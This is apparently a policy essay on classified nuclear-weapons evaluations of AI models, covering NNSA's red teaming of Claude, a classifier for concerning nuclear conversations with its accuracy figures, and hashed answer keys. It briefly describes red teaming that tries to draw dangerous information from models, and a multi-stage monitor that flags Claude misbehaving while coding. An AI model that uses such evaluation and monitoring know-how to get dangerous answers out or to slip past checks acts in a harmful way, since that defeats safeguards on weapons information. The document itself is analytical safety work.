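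The developer then moves the model onto an accredited network, which officials have approved for certain categories of information up to a certain level. The developer can copy the weights onto the government's own computers, or a cloud company can host the model in a data centre for classified work. The network's approval must cover both the level and the category of the answer key. Officials may have approved a Top Secret network for intelligence reports but not for Restricted Data, and a network approved for Secret Restricted Data can't hold a Top Secret answer key.

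NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services, the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for such data. The 2024 tests also used Amazon's cloud, but that earlier system may have had a narrower approval for Restricted Data, or none. If it had none, the graders would have had to keep the most sensitive parts of the answer key somewhere else, and could not have let the model write freely about them. NNSA intends the new cloud for its own laboratories and plants, and did not mention testing developers' models on it, but a shared system would let specialists at several sites work on one test.

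Next, the team chooses which version of the model to test. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also filter the answers. Testing a model with these safeguards shows how it would respond to a member of the public. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, better shows what the model knows. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right. Its score is 30%, but it may know the answers to as many as 70. The team should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, and test both versions if the developer will provide them.

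The test needs weapons specialists to judge the answers and elicitation specialists to draw out the model's best performance. Elicitation takes time. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4 card that it gives models search and research tools, lets them reason at length in most tests, and rewrites its prompts after studying the failures. An engineer without a clearance can do all of this for unclassified questions but can't study failed answers to classified ones.

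The specialists write the questions and the answer key from classified documents, for which each of them must have a need-to-know. They should finish the key before they read any of the model's answers, so that a fluent answer doesn't influence what they accept as correct. Two specialists can then mark the same answers separately and compare their marks. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between uncleared graders, because both specialists can check the reference. If the model proposes something the key doesn't cover, a weapons laboratory may be able to test it with its own codes, as Livermore did for the Nth Country design.

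Finally, the team stores the records on the accredited network. The team can read and mark suspect transcripts immediately, though DOE's rules on reviewing working papers presumably still apply. If the team tests thousands of answers, it may have to choose which ones to keep.

Old transcripts are worth keeping because graders may need to rescore them when their standards change. For Anthropic's trials on biological weapons, the consulting firm Deloitte updated its scoring guide between two rounds of testing, then used the new guide to recalculate the result for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A classified team that had destroyed its transcripts could not rescore an older model this way without running the test again.

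### NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its work with NNSA. The Opus 4 card dates the "formal partnership" to February 2024. In a February 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that in April 2024 it became the first leading developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Both dates can be right if the partners agreed in February and began testing in April. Anthropic's August 2025 post puts the partnership itself in April, but the more specific statements are probably right.

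NNSA's specialists first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They were "red teaming" the model, trying to make it reveal dangerous information as a malicious user might. By the time Anthropic disclosed the work that November in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

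Red teaming doesn't necessarily produce a score. A specialist may follow up one worrying answer for an hour and never ask the next model the same thing. This works well for discovering what a model can do, but it makes two models hard to compare. Anthropic says it received summary metrics from NNSA, but it is unclear whether they came from a fixed set of questions.

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that, according to Axios, called on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. DOE's NNSA had already been testing Claude for about six months. Biden left office three months later, and it is unclear whether DOE still treats the instruction as binding. The Trump administration has since created its own classified testing programme under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

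The testing of Claude continued under the new president. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year red teaming its models and that the evaluations were continuing. By then the partners had also built a classifier, a program that flags worrying nuclear conversations.

It is harder to tell which later models NNSA tested. Scientists from several DOE laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam the week it came out in February 2025, but they gave it research problems from their own fields, mainly to see how useful it would be for science, rather than red teaming it for weapons knowledge. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it ran no nuclear tests of its own, so its evidence on nuclear risk had to come from NNSA. But it described the partnership only in general terms and did not say whether NNSA had tested Opus 4 before the release.

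### The break in 2026

In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, traces the order to a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a "supply chain risk". Trump gave agencies six months, until around the end of August, to phase out the company's products.

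An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The nuclear tests were only a small part of that review. DOE was also using Claude at Lawrence Livermore, and in December 2025 Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership with the department that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Taken literally, the order would stop NNSA from running Claude even to find out how dangerous it was, although the dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude could help someone build a bomb.

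Neither DOE nor Anthropic appears to have announced the outcome of the review by early December 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The contents list of Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes radiological and nuclear risks along with chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section, as does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September.

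NNSA may still have been testing Anthropic's models when the company dropped the nuclear section from the Mythos Preview card. That card was Anthropic's first under a new version of its policy on severe risks, which may be why it dropped the section. Anthropic also wrote in the card that outside groups, "including government organizations", had tested the model for several dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It named no agencies in that passage, so the testers could have been British, or American officials interested only in chemistry and biology.

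The President's order did not end all classified work with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reported in June that the company had worked with US intelligence agencies to test the security of the government's own systems. According to the unnamed official, the model identified some weaknesses within hours, though it had not necessarily exploited them in that time. The agencies did this through Project Glasswing, a security programme that Anthropic launched in April, after the order. Agencies could evidently still work with the company when they wanted to, at least during the phase-out. But these agencies had an interest in finding weaknesses in their own networks, so their decision to work with Anthropic is weak evidence of what NNSA did.

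NNSA may therefore still be testing Claude, or it may have stopped at any time since March. If NNSA has stopped and Anthropic still runs no nuclear tests of its own, the company probably has no graded evidence of how accurately its newest models answer questions about weapons design.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory has shown that a leading model can run on a classified system for everyday work. Its Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network in 2025, and in August of that year NNSA (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models. The machine has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips and serves researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. NNSA cited studying how plutonium ages as one example of their work.

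Using a model for research is different from evaluating it. A physicist who asks for help with a calculation needs to judge only whether the answer is good enough for her work, and she can correct it herself. An evaluator has to grade every model the same way and estimate what an outsider could achieve with it. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the work on Venado as scientific and technical research. It mentions evaluations with Los Alamos separately, and those concern laboratory biology.

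Still, Venado could make a nuclear evaluation of OpenAI's models much easier. The laboratories already have the models on a classified network, and some of their cleared scientists have presumably become good at using them. The laboratories would also need questions, an answer key and a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI and DOE signed an agreement in December 2025 that could lead to such a project, because it sets up a way to share information and leaves specific projects to later agreements. But it does not commit either side to testing the models for weapons knowledge.

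### What government testers do with other developers

The government's newer testing programme concentrates on hacking, according to published descriptions, though it could include nuclear questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities in which the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The White House finalized the testing framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

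The Commerce Department has its own testing centre. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test models before release. The department later renamed it CAISI, and by October 2026 it was called CAISSI. That month the data company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry test for government agencies and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A private company can develop a chemistry test more easily than a nuclear one because chemistry has no counterpart to the born secret doctrine.

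Developers also work together on the subject through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a joint project that draws on member companies and outside nuclear experts and publishes material only after expert review. Such a project can help companies share methods, but it can't give their uncleared staff a classified answer key.

Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have had NNSA test its models for nuclear weapons knowledge in a classified setting. NNSA may have tested other developers' models without announcing it.

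### Too few people with both skills

A cleared specialist who prompts a model badly will underestimate it. She may ask each question once, worded as she would for a colleague, and mark the answer wrong. Someone with more practice might ask the model to work through the problem in stages, check its own figures and try again. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, it has about an 83% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The extra attempts help only a user who can recognize the right answer, so graders should report both the single-attempt and five-attempt rates.

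Poor elicitation looks much like ignorance in the results. In either case, the model does well on open questions, which the developer prompted, and badly on secret ones, which the specialists prompted. Warning signs of poor elicitation include different specialists getting very different scores from the same model, and scores rising over several weeks although nobody has changed the model.

The government could clear some of the developer's engineers, but background investigations take time, and the engineers may change jobs. The developer could instead refine its prompts on unclassified practice questions and send them in with the model. That would help with general technique, but not with failures specific to the classified questions. A second AI model inside the network could also study the failed answers and rewrite the prompts. This seems promising now that models can do long technical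 tasks by themselves, but someone with a clearance would still have to check that the second model wasn't copying parts of the answer key into the prompts.

### Delay and the wrong version

NNSA's first tests were late by industry standards, because Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when they began. The pilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to end in February 2025, the same month Anthropic released that model's successor.

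Developers have sped up since then. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later. It released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. If a six-month classified test of Mythos Preview had begun in late February, the result would have arrived after Fable 5 and days before Fable 5.1.

A late result may be accurate for the model that the graders tested, but it is a mistake to apply it to a newer one. The best remedy is to keep the questions and answer key ready, so that the team only has to load each new model, prompt it and mark its answers. A test that needs new questions will take longer.

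Testing earlier brings a different problem, because the developer may keep training the model after handing over a copy. Anthropic had this difficulty in the biological weapons trial for its Opus 4 card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. But the Sonnet group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Some of the 21-point gap between the two models may come from the snapshot, though Anthropic did not expect the difference to change its conclusion.

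Outsiders to a classified test would see only an unexplained gap, if anything. The team can prevent some confusion by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the fingerprint matches the released model's, the graders tested the right weights, but the model they tested may still have behaved differently from the released one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable blocks some requests that Mythos answers. A complete record therefore also lists the model's filters, instructions and tools.

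### Missing web search and tools

Members of the public can use a model that searches the web, runs calculations and reads long documents. A model on a classified network can't search the live web, because its queries could reveal secrets. The team can copy scientific papers and software onto the network but must guess in advance which ones the model will need.

Without these tools, the model will probably lose most of its marks on questions that require looking something up or doing a long calculation. The graders may notice that its reasoning is sound but its figures are out of date. The team could let the model do its research on an unclassified computer and carry the transcript to the classified network for marking. But if the model worked out a classified answer during that research, the team would have a spill, meaning classified information on an unclassified system.

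Uplift is even harder to measure in a classified setting. A trial like Anthropic's needs one group with the model and one without, and both groups need internet access so that they can work as real users would. Anything correct they worked out about a nuclear weapon could be born secret. The government could clear twenty participants, as Livermore cleared its Nth Country designers, but their sources would still be on the open internet while their work would be on a classified network. They could print articles and carry them in, but this would make the trial slower and less realistic.

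A classified network can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the model can read the laboratory's files, it may find the answers there and score well on secret facts that an ordinary user couldn't get from it. A laboratory that used the same installation for research and testing would need to cut off access to those files during the test.

### Protecting the weights

A developer that sends its weights to the government gives up some control over its most valuable property. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes unreleased weights as high-value targets for foreign spies. Classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, which are harder to attack but not immune. CSIS is more worried about the less protected places around these networks, such as partner companies and the computers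 where staff prepare data. The weights may pass through some of these places on their way to the isolated network.

Classified information could also get into the model. Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, but training it on classified answers would, and the developer probably couldn't take that copy back afterward. The team should delete the copy after the test or keep it on the classified network.

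This would affect which models get scored, but it would not directly lower any model's score. A cautious developer might withhold its newest model until release, offer only an older one, or refuse to provide the version without safeguards. The classified results would then cover the models that matter least, and a reader who saw only an average might not notice.

### Measuring what the setting costs

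The team can estimate some of these losses by running the same unclassified questions outside and inside the network. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, each marked in the same way:

| Where the model runs | Web search | Who writes the prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computers | Yes | Developer | 85% |
| Developer's computers | No | Developer | 75% |
| Classified network | No | Developer | 74% |
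| Classified network | No | Weapons specialists | 62% |

Losing web search lowers the score by ten points, and using the specialists' prompts lowers it by twelve. The move itself lowers it by one point, or a single question, which could easily be chance. If the score fell by fifteen points at that stage, the team should check whether it had received the wrong version or installed it badly.

Suppose the model then scores 40% on the secret questions. The team would know that this probably underestimates what the model could do for a skilled user, and that it should work on its prompts before running the test again. But it would be wrong to add the 23 lost points and call the result 63%, because the web may be little help with a fact that the government has kept off it, while better prompts could help more on a long problem than on a short one.

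## Getting usable results back to people without clearance

The graders in that example know that the model scored 40% on the secret questions. Most of the people at the company who must act on the result have no clearance, so someone has to turn the marked answers into a message they are allowed to read. The message can't confirm particular answers, since even a few verdicts can reveal a secret, but it still has to be specific enough to change what the company does.

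### What a developer can do with each kind of result

The company most urgently needs to know whether it can release the model, and with which safeguards. It also wants to know whether the model is more dangerous than the last one, and what to fix. Fixes were part of the plan from the start of NNSA's work with Anthropic. In November 2024, Anthropic's Marina Favaro told Axios that the tests would help developers build stronger safeguards.

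| Form of result | What the developer can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Release the model or hold it back | How close the model came to the limit |
| Coarse score | Compare the model with earlier ones | Which subjects the model is good at |
| Written guidance | Change training or filters on a subject | The evidence behind the advice |
| List of warning signs | Build a program that watches for misuse | Whether the model can answer the questions it receives |

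A pass or fail is probably the easiest result to release. The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent, since officials treated its success as unclassified while keeping nearly everything else secret. But a developer who gets only a pass or fail can't tell when its models are approaching the limit. Suppose a model fails if it scores above 60%, and four successive models score 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%. The developer hears "pass" three times, then "fail" when the fourth model is almost ready for release.

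Reporting the score in bands of 20 points would give some warning, because the third model would move up from the 20–39% band to the 40–59% band. But bands would hide the rise from 20% to 35%, and they would make a rise from 59% to 61% look like a real step, even though that is only two questions in a hundred and could easily be chance.

A pass-or-fail report leaves out how close a model came to a limit, which can affect how the model is released. For the bioweapons-planning trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had decided that risk would stay acceptable if a model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less. Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied them by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53, so both would have passed. But Anthropic thought the Opus result was too close to the limit to rule out a danger, and released that model with stronger protections than Sonnet.

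A coarse score is more useful if each level has a plain description. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts on chemical and biological weapons to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 was like having a world-leading expert. NNSA could use a similar scale without revealing any answers. But specialists may disagree about the level. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. A classified team should at least report the spread of such ratings, because an average alone would give the developer a middling score that none of the experts had given.

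Written guidance can show the developer where to act, but narrow guidance can reveal the secret. In the bakery example, the advice "block questions about malt" reveals the secret ingredient. "Block questions about ingredients" is safer to release, but it also blocks home bakers. Any list of warning signs has the same trade-off. It usually has to be broader than the secret it protects, so it will also flag some innocent people.

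### What Anthropic has published about NNSA's results

The Opus 4 card contains one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. According to Anthropic, NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company in order to protect sensitive nuclear information. NNSA withholds the questions, the answers and presumably most of the detail. Anthropic uses the results it receives to design safety measures but does not publish them.

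Readers of the card don't even learn whether the model passed. By contrast, Anthropic wrote more than ten pages on biology, describing each test and usually giving a threshold and a score. It withheld some sensitive biology results too, but gave its complete assessment to the outside partners who tested the model.

This matters because the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on severe risks at the time, set one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on which protections Opus 4 needed. In the card, Anthropic justified that decision almost entirely with biological evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether NNSA's metrics agreed with that evidence or were too coarse to affect the decision.

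Anthropic could probably also publish the date of NNSA's last test and the version it tested without harm. These details would reveal nothing about weapon design, and they would show whether the evidence was current.

### How Anthropic covers nuclear risk in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its main safety policy, the third version of which took effect on 24 February. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has separate weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. It also has a threshold for AI that might speed up the work of large research teams, and it lists "weapons development" as an example of a field where this could happen. Anthropic writes that its tests for that threshold will for now concentrate on AI research.

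Anthropic's periodic reviews follow the same categories. The February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* has sections on known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The August 2026 edition lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

According to an appendix to the February report, Anthropic gives priority to threats that are both very damaging and likely, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and background conditions. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that pattern. Nuclear weapons could rank below biological ones on these criteria, since no private group has ever built a nuclear weapon and fissile material is scarce.

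The new policy came into force within days of President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had presumably been drafting the policy for much longer, so the timing is weak evidence that the two are connected.

Anthropic still addresses nuclear risk, but in a document written to satisfy regulators and no longer in the voluntary policy that shapes most of what it publishes about its models. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote that its version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how it assesses and mitigates radiological and nuclear threats, along with chemical, biological and cyber ones.

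Anthropic reports tests under the two documents in its system cards. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it wrote that outside evaluators test its models under the compliance framework and that their findings contribute to release decisions. It promised to describe their contributions in the relevant sections, but the card has no nuclear section. The June card for Fable 5 also lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear one. In the executive summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, dated 22 September, Anthropic gives its judgement only on chemical and biological weapons.

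The newest model seems to continue the pattern. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments on that model's system card under headings that mostly carry the card's own section numbers. The headings include biological threats, autonomy, alignment and hacking, but there is no nuclear heading. He concentrates on what is new in each card, so he might have left out a short unchanged passage. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the safeguards on Fable as covering cybersecurity and biology.

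The Fable 5 card lists new filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival AI systems, but none for nuclear information. This does not mean that Anthropic has no nuclear safeguards. It added the new filters to a standard set, which may still include the nuclear filter it built with NNSA in 2025. That filter is the most detailed public example of a usable result from classified testing.

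### How NNSA and Anthropic built the nuclear classifier

The filter is a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign, much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. (It has nothing to do with DOE's classifiers, the officials who review documents.)

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that NNSA staff had used their year of red teaming Claude to compile a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list in a form it could lawfully share with Anthropic's staff. In *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), Favaro told WIRED that the list is controlled but not classified. Other companies can therefore use it, but the public can't read it.

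Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a program that could check conversations as they happened. They needed examples to test it, but users' conversations were private and NNSA's test questions might have been classified. So NNSA supplied some prompts it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. An Anthropic spokesperson put the number at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

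Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose specialists checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic revised the classifier based on their comments, and the two organizations repeated the process.

NNSA could check the labels openly because a label describes the conversation without revealing the correct answer. In the bakery example, a guard might stop everyone who asks how much of any ingredient goes into the dough. He stops both the person who guesses malt and the one who guesses sugar, so neither can learn from being stopped who was right.

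For the same reason, the classifier can't replace an answer key. It should flag a conversation in which a user asks for help with a weapon, even if the model invents every figure, but it may miss a correct secret that the model works out while helping with what looks like an ordinary physics exercise. Given the same requests, a model that knew nothing about nuclear weapons could set off the same flags as one that knew a great deal. Anthropic's 96% accuracy figure therefore applies only to the classifier and is no evidence of how often Claude's answers are right.

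### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the synthetic prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the benign ones. It passed the other 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had wrongly flagged benign conversations as harmful, and was later corrected.

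Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but anyone can work it out from the percentages. Let *h* be the harmful share. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so all of its errors came from the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed:

0.052*h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

*h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were harmful, though the share could be as low as 71% or as high as 75% because Anthropic rounded its figures. In a test of 300 prompts, that makes about 220 harmful prompts and about 80 benign ones. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful prompts.

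Eighty prompts is a small sample for judging false alarms. If the classifier actually flagged 3.7% of benign prompts like these, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of flagging none of the 80. By the usual statistical standard, the result is compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 3.7%. Anthropic says the result suggests the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but 80 prompts can't support a claim that strong. The detection rate is better established because it comes from a larger group. Allowing only for sampling error, it is between about 91% and 97%.

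The overall accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. If half of them had been benign, the same classifier would have scored 97.4%. Accuracy is almost meaningless for real traffic, which is far more lopsided than either mix. If one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The share of flags that are correct is a more useful figure for the people who read them. Out of a million conversations, 100 would be concerning at that rate, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 benign conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

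| False-alarm rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The calculation probably overstates the number of false alarms, because it applies one false-alarm rate to all traffic. Most people who use Claude are not discussing anything nuclear, and the classifier is unlikely to flag their conversations. If only one conversation in 100 touched on a nuclear subject, and the 1% rate applied only to those, there would be about 100 false flags per million conversations, and nearly half of all flags would be correct. Both the one in 10,000 and the one in 100 are invented, since Anthropic has said only that nuclear conversations are rare.

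Even so, the test could not have shown which row of the table applies. To establish a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 benign prompts with no flags. Generating that many would be easy, but NNSA's specialists would hardly have time to check the labels.

The synthetic prompts grew out of NNSA's examples, and the classifier out of NNSA's list, so both could omit a kind of dangerous request that NNSA had overlooked. The classifier would then score well on the test despite a serious gap in what it catches. It is also unclear whether Anthropic set some prompts aside for a final test. If it measured the 94.8% on prompts it had already used to improve the classifier, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

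### What happened in real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's conversations, and it soon raised false alarms that the synthetic prompts had not produced. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news at the time, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

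A second review step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes. It summarizes a number of flagged conversations together, so it has more context than the classifier, which evaluates each one alone. For example, a question about a country's bomb programme may look suspicious by itself but seem to reflect an interest in current affairs when many other conversations mention the same news story.

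A second step can help a great deal even if it is imperfect. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, suppose the review discards 99% of the false flags and wrongly discards 5% of the correct ones. About 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, up from fewer than one in 100. However, the two steps together would catch 90% of the concerning conversations, down from 94.8% with the first step alone.

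Anthropic's February report gives figures for a similar arrangement, which checks whether Claude misbehaves while writing code for the company's staff. One AI model raises about 10,000 flags a week, another removes common false alarms, and a third tool summarizes the rest. A researcher then reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic has not published a comparable count for nuclear flags, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms the second step caught or how many real threats it dismissed.

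Anthropic reported one success, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own testers. They had sent the prompts to Claude as part of their routine work and did not know that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts to suit the classifier, but a real spy would presumably try to look harmless.

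An uncleared employee who reads a conversation that is still flagged after both steps can often tell what the user wanted, but not whether the attempt succeeded. The transcript may also need the same handling as a suspect test output.

### The critics

WIRED asked two outside experts about the project in October 2025. The harsher was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. She argued that a model is limited by its training data. If NNSA tested a version of Claude not trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result would show that the model lacked the data, not that the testers' prompts were thorough. She thought a classifier built on that inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be quite inadequate. She also thought Anthropic was assuming, without evidence, that its models would develop nuclear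 capabilities with no further training.

Khlaaf is right that a failure to find something is little evidence of how good the search was. NNSA could check its prompts by giving a copy of the model some classified documents on the accredited network and seeing whether the prompts drew the information out. If they didn't, the prompts would be inadequate. It is unclear whether NNSA has done anything like this.

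Her objection to the classifier is weaker. NNSA's specialists know from their own work which subjects matter, so they could write a good list of warning signs even if Claude had answered every question badly. A filter can also be useful before the model it guards becomes dangerous. Anthropic told WIRED roughly the same thing, describing the classifier as part of its effort to build safety systems ahead of future risks.

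The claim that models won't gain nuclear capabilities without special training is also less plausible now than when it was made. Anthropic reports that, during testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, whose answers could not have been in their training data. A model that can do new physics might work out some things about weapons that it never read. It could not work out the results of secret test explosions that way, so Khlaaf's point about data still holds for those.

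Oliver Stephenson, an AI expert at the Federation of American Scientists, took the danger more seriously. He told WIRED that current models did not worry him much in most cases, but that nobody knew what they would be able to do in five years, so caution made sense. He complained that so much of the work is classified that outsiders can hardly judge what difference the classifier has made, and have to put a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into it. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risks it was worried about.

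Neither NNSA nor Anthropic really answered him. In its statement to WIRED, NNSA stressed its expertise in nuclear and radiological security. A year earlier, its associate administrator Wendin Smith had similarly told Axios that the agency was "uniquely situated" to support such tests. That expertise is a good reason to let NNSA write the list, but it doesn't help anyone else check it. Anthropic could address part of the complaint without NNSA's permission, for instance by publishing the number of benign prompts and the rate of false alarms in real traffic.

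Another developer could do some of the checking by writing its own prompts, asking NNSA to label them, and counting how many the classifier got right. This would expose any faults that came from Anthropic's choice of prompts, but not gaps in NNSA's idea of what is dangerous. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

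## Checking answers against a key that stays hidden

NNSA keeps its questions and answer key to itself, so everyone else has to trust its grading. Cryptographers know several ways to check a secret without revealing it, and some of them might let an outsider score a model against a key she can't read. She would still learn something about the key from any result, so these methods can only limit how much she learns.

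### Publishing the key in hashed form

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the text except by guessing texts and hashing each guess. To check passwords, a website stores only the hash of each password, hashes whatever the user types, and compares the two.

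Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing answer keys for dangerous subjects in the same way:

1. Several experts write questions with short answers, hash the answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and send back hashes of those answers too.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
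4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, each with the hash of its answer.
5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers in the same way, and counts the matches.

If the boiling point of water were secret, the public would see the question and a meaningless string in place of "100". The auditor wouldn't see the answer either, but could still tell that the experts agreed on it. The experts combine each answer with its question before hashing, so that nobody can hash a long list of likely answers once and look for matches across the whole test.

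Anyone who downloads the key can test guesses of her own, however, and a multiple-choice question with four options falls after four guesses at most. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. The table shows how long it would take to try every candidate answer to one question:

| Candidate answers | One second per guess, one processor | One second per guess, 1,000 processors | One minute per guess, one processor | One minute per guess, 1,000 processors |
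|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 1 second | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 9,000 | 2.5 hours | 9 seconds | 6 days | 9 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 1.9 years | 17 hours |

The middle row represents a quantity that is stated to three significant figures and could lie anywhere within a range of ten powers of ten. Many technical answers are numbers of this kind, and known physics often narrows the range much further. The slow hash also slows down honest users. A developer with 6,000 answers to check would need 100 hours on one processor core.

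A language model can shorten the search by ranking the candidates. If the right answer is among its hundred best guesses, finding it takes less than two hours on one core, even with the slow hash. Bricman acknowledges this problem but replies that such a model partly had the knowledge already, and that a hashed key only has to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the information. That may be enough for some subjects, but here the person guessing might work for a government with many thousands of processors. Nobody can withdraw a published hash or limit the guesses made against it, whereas a cleared grader can stop replying when the requests look suspicious.

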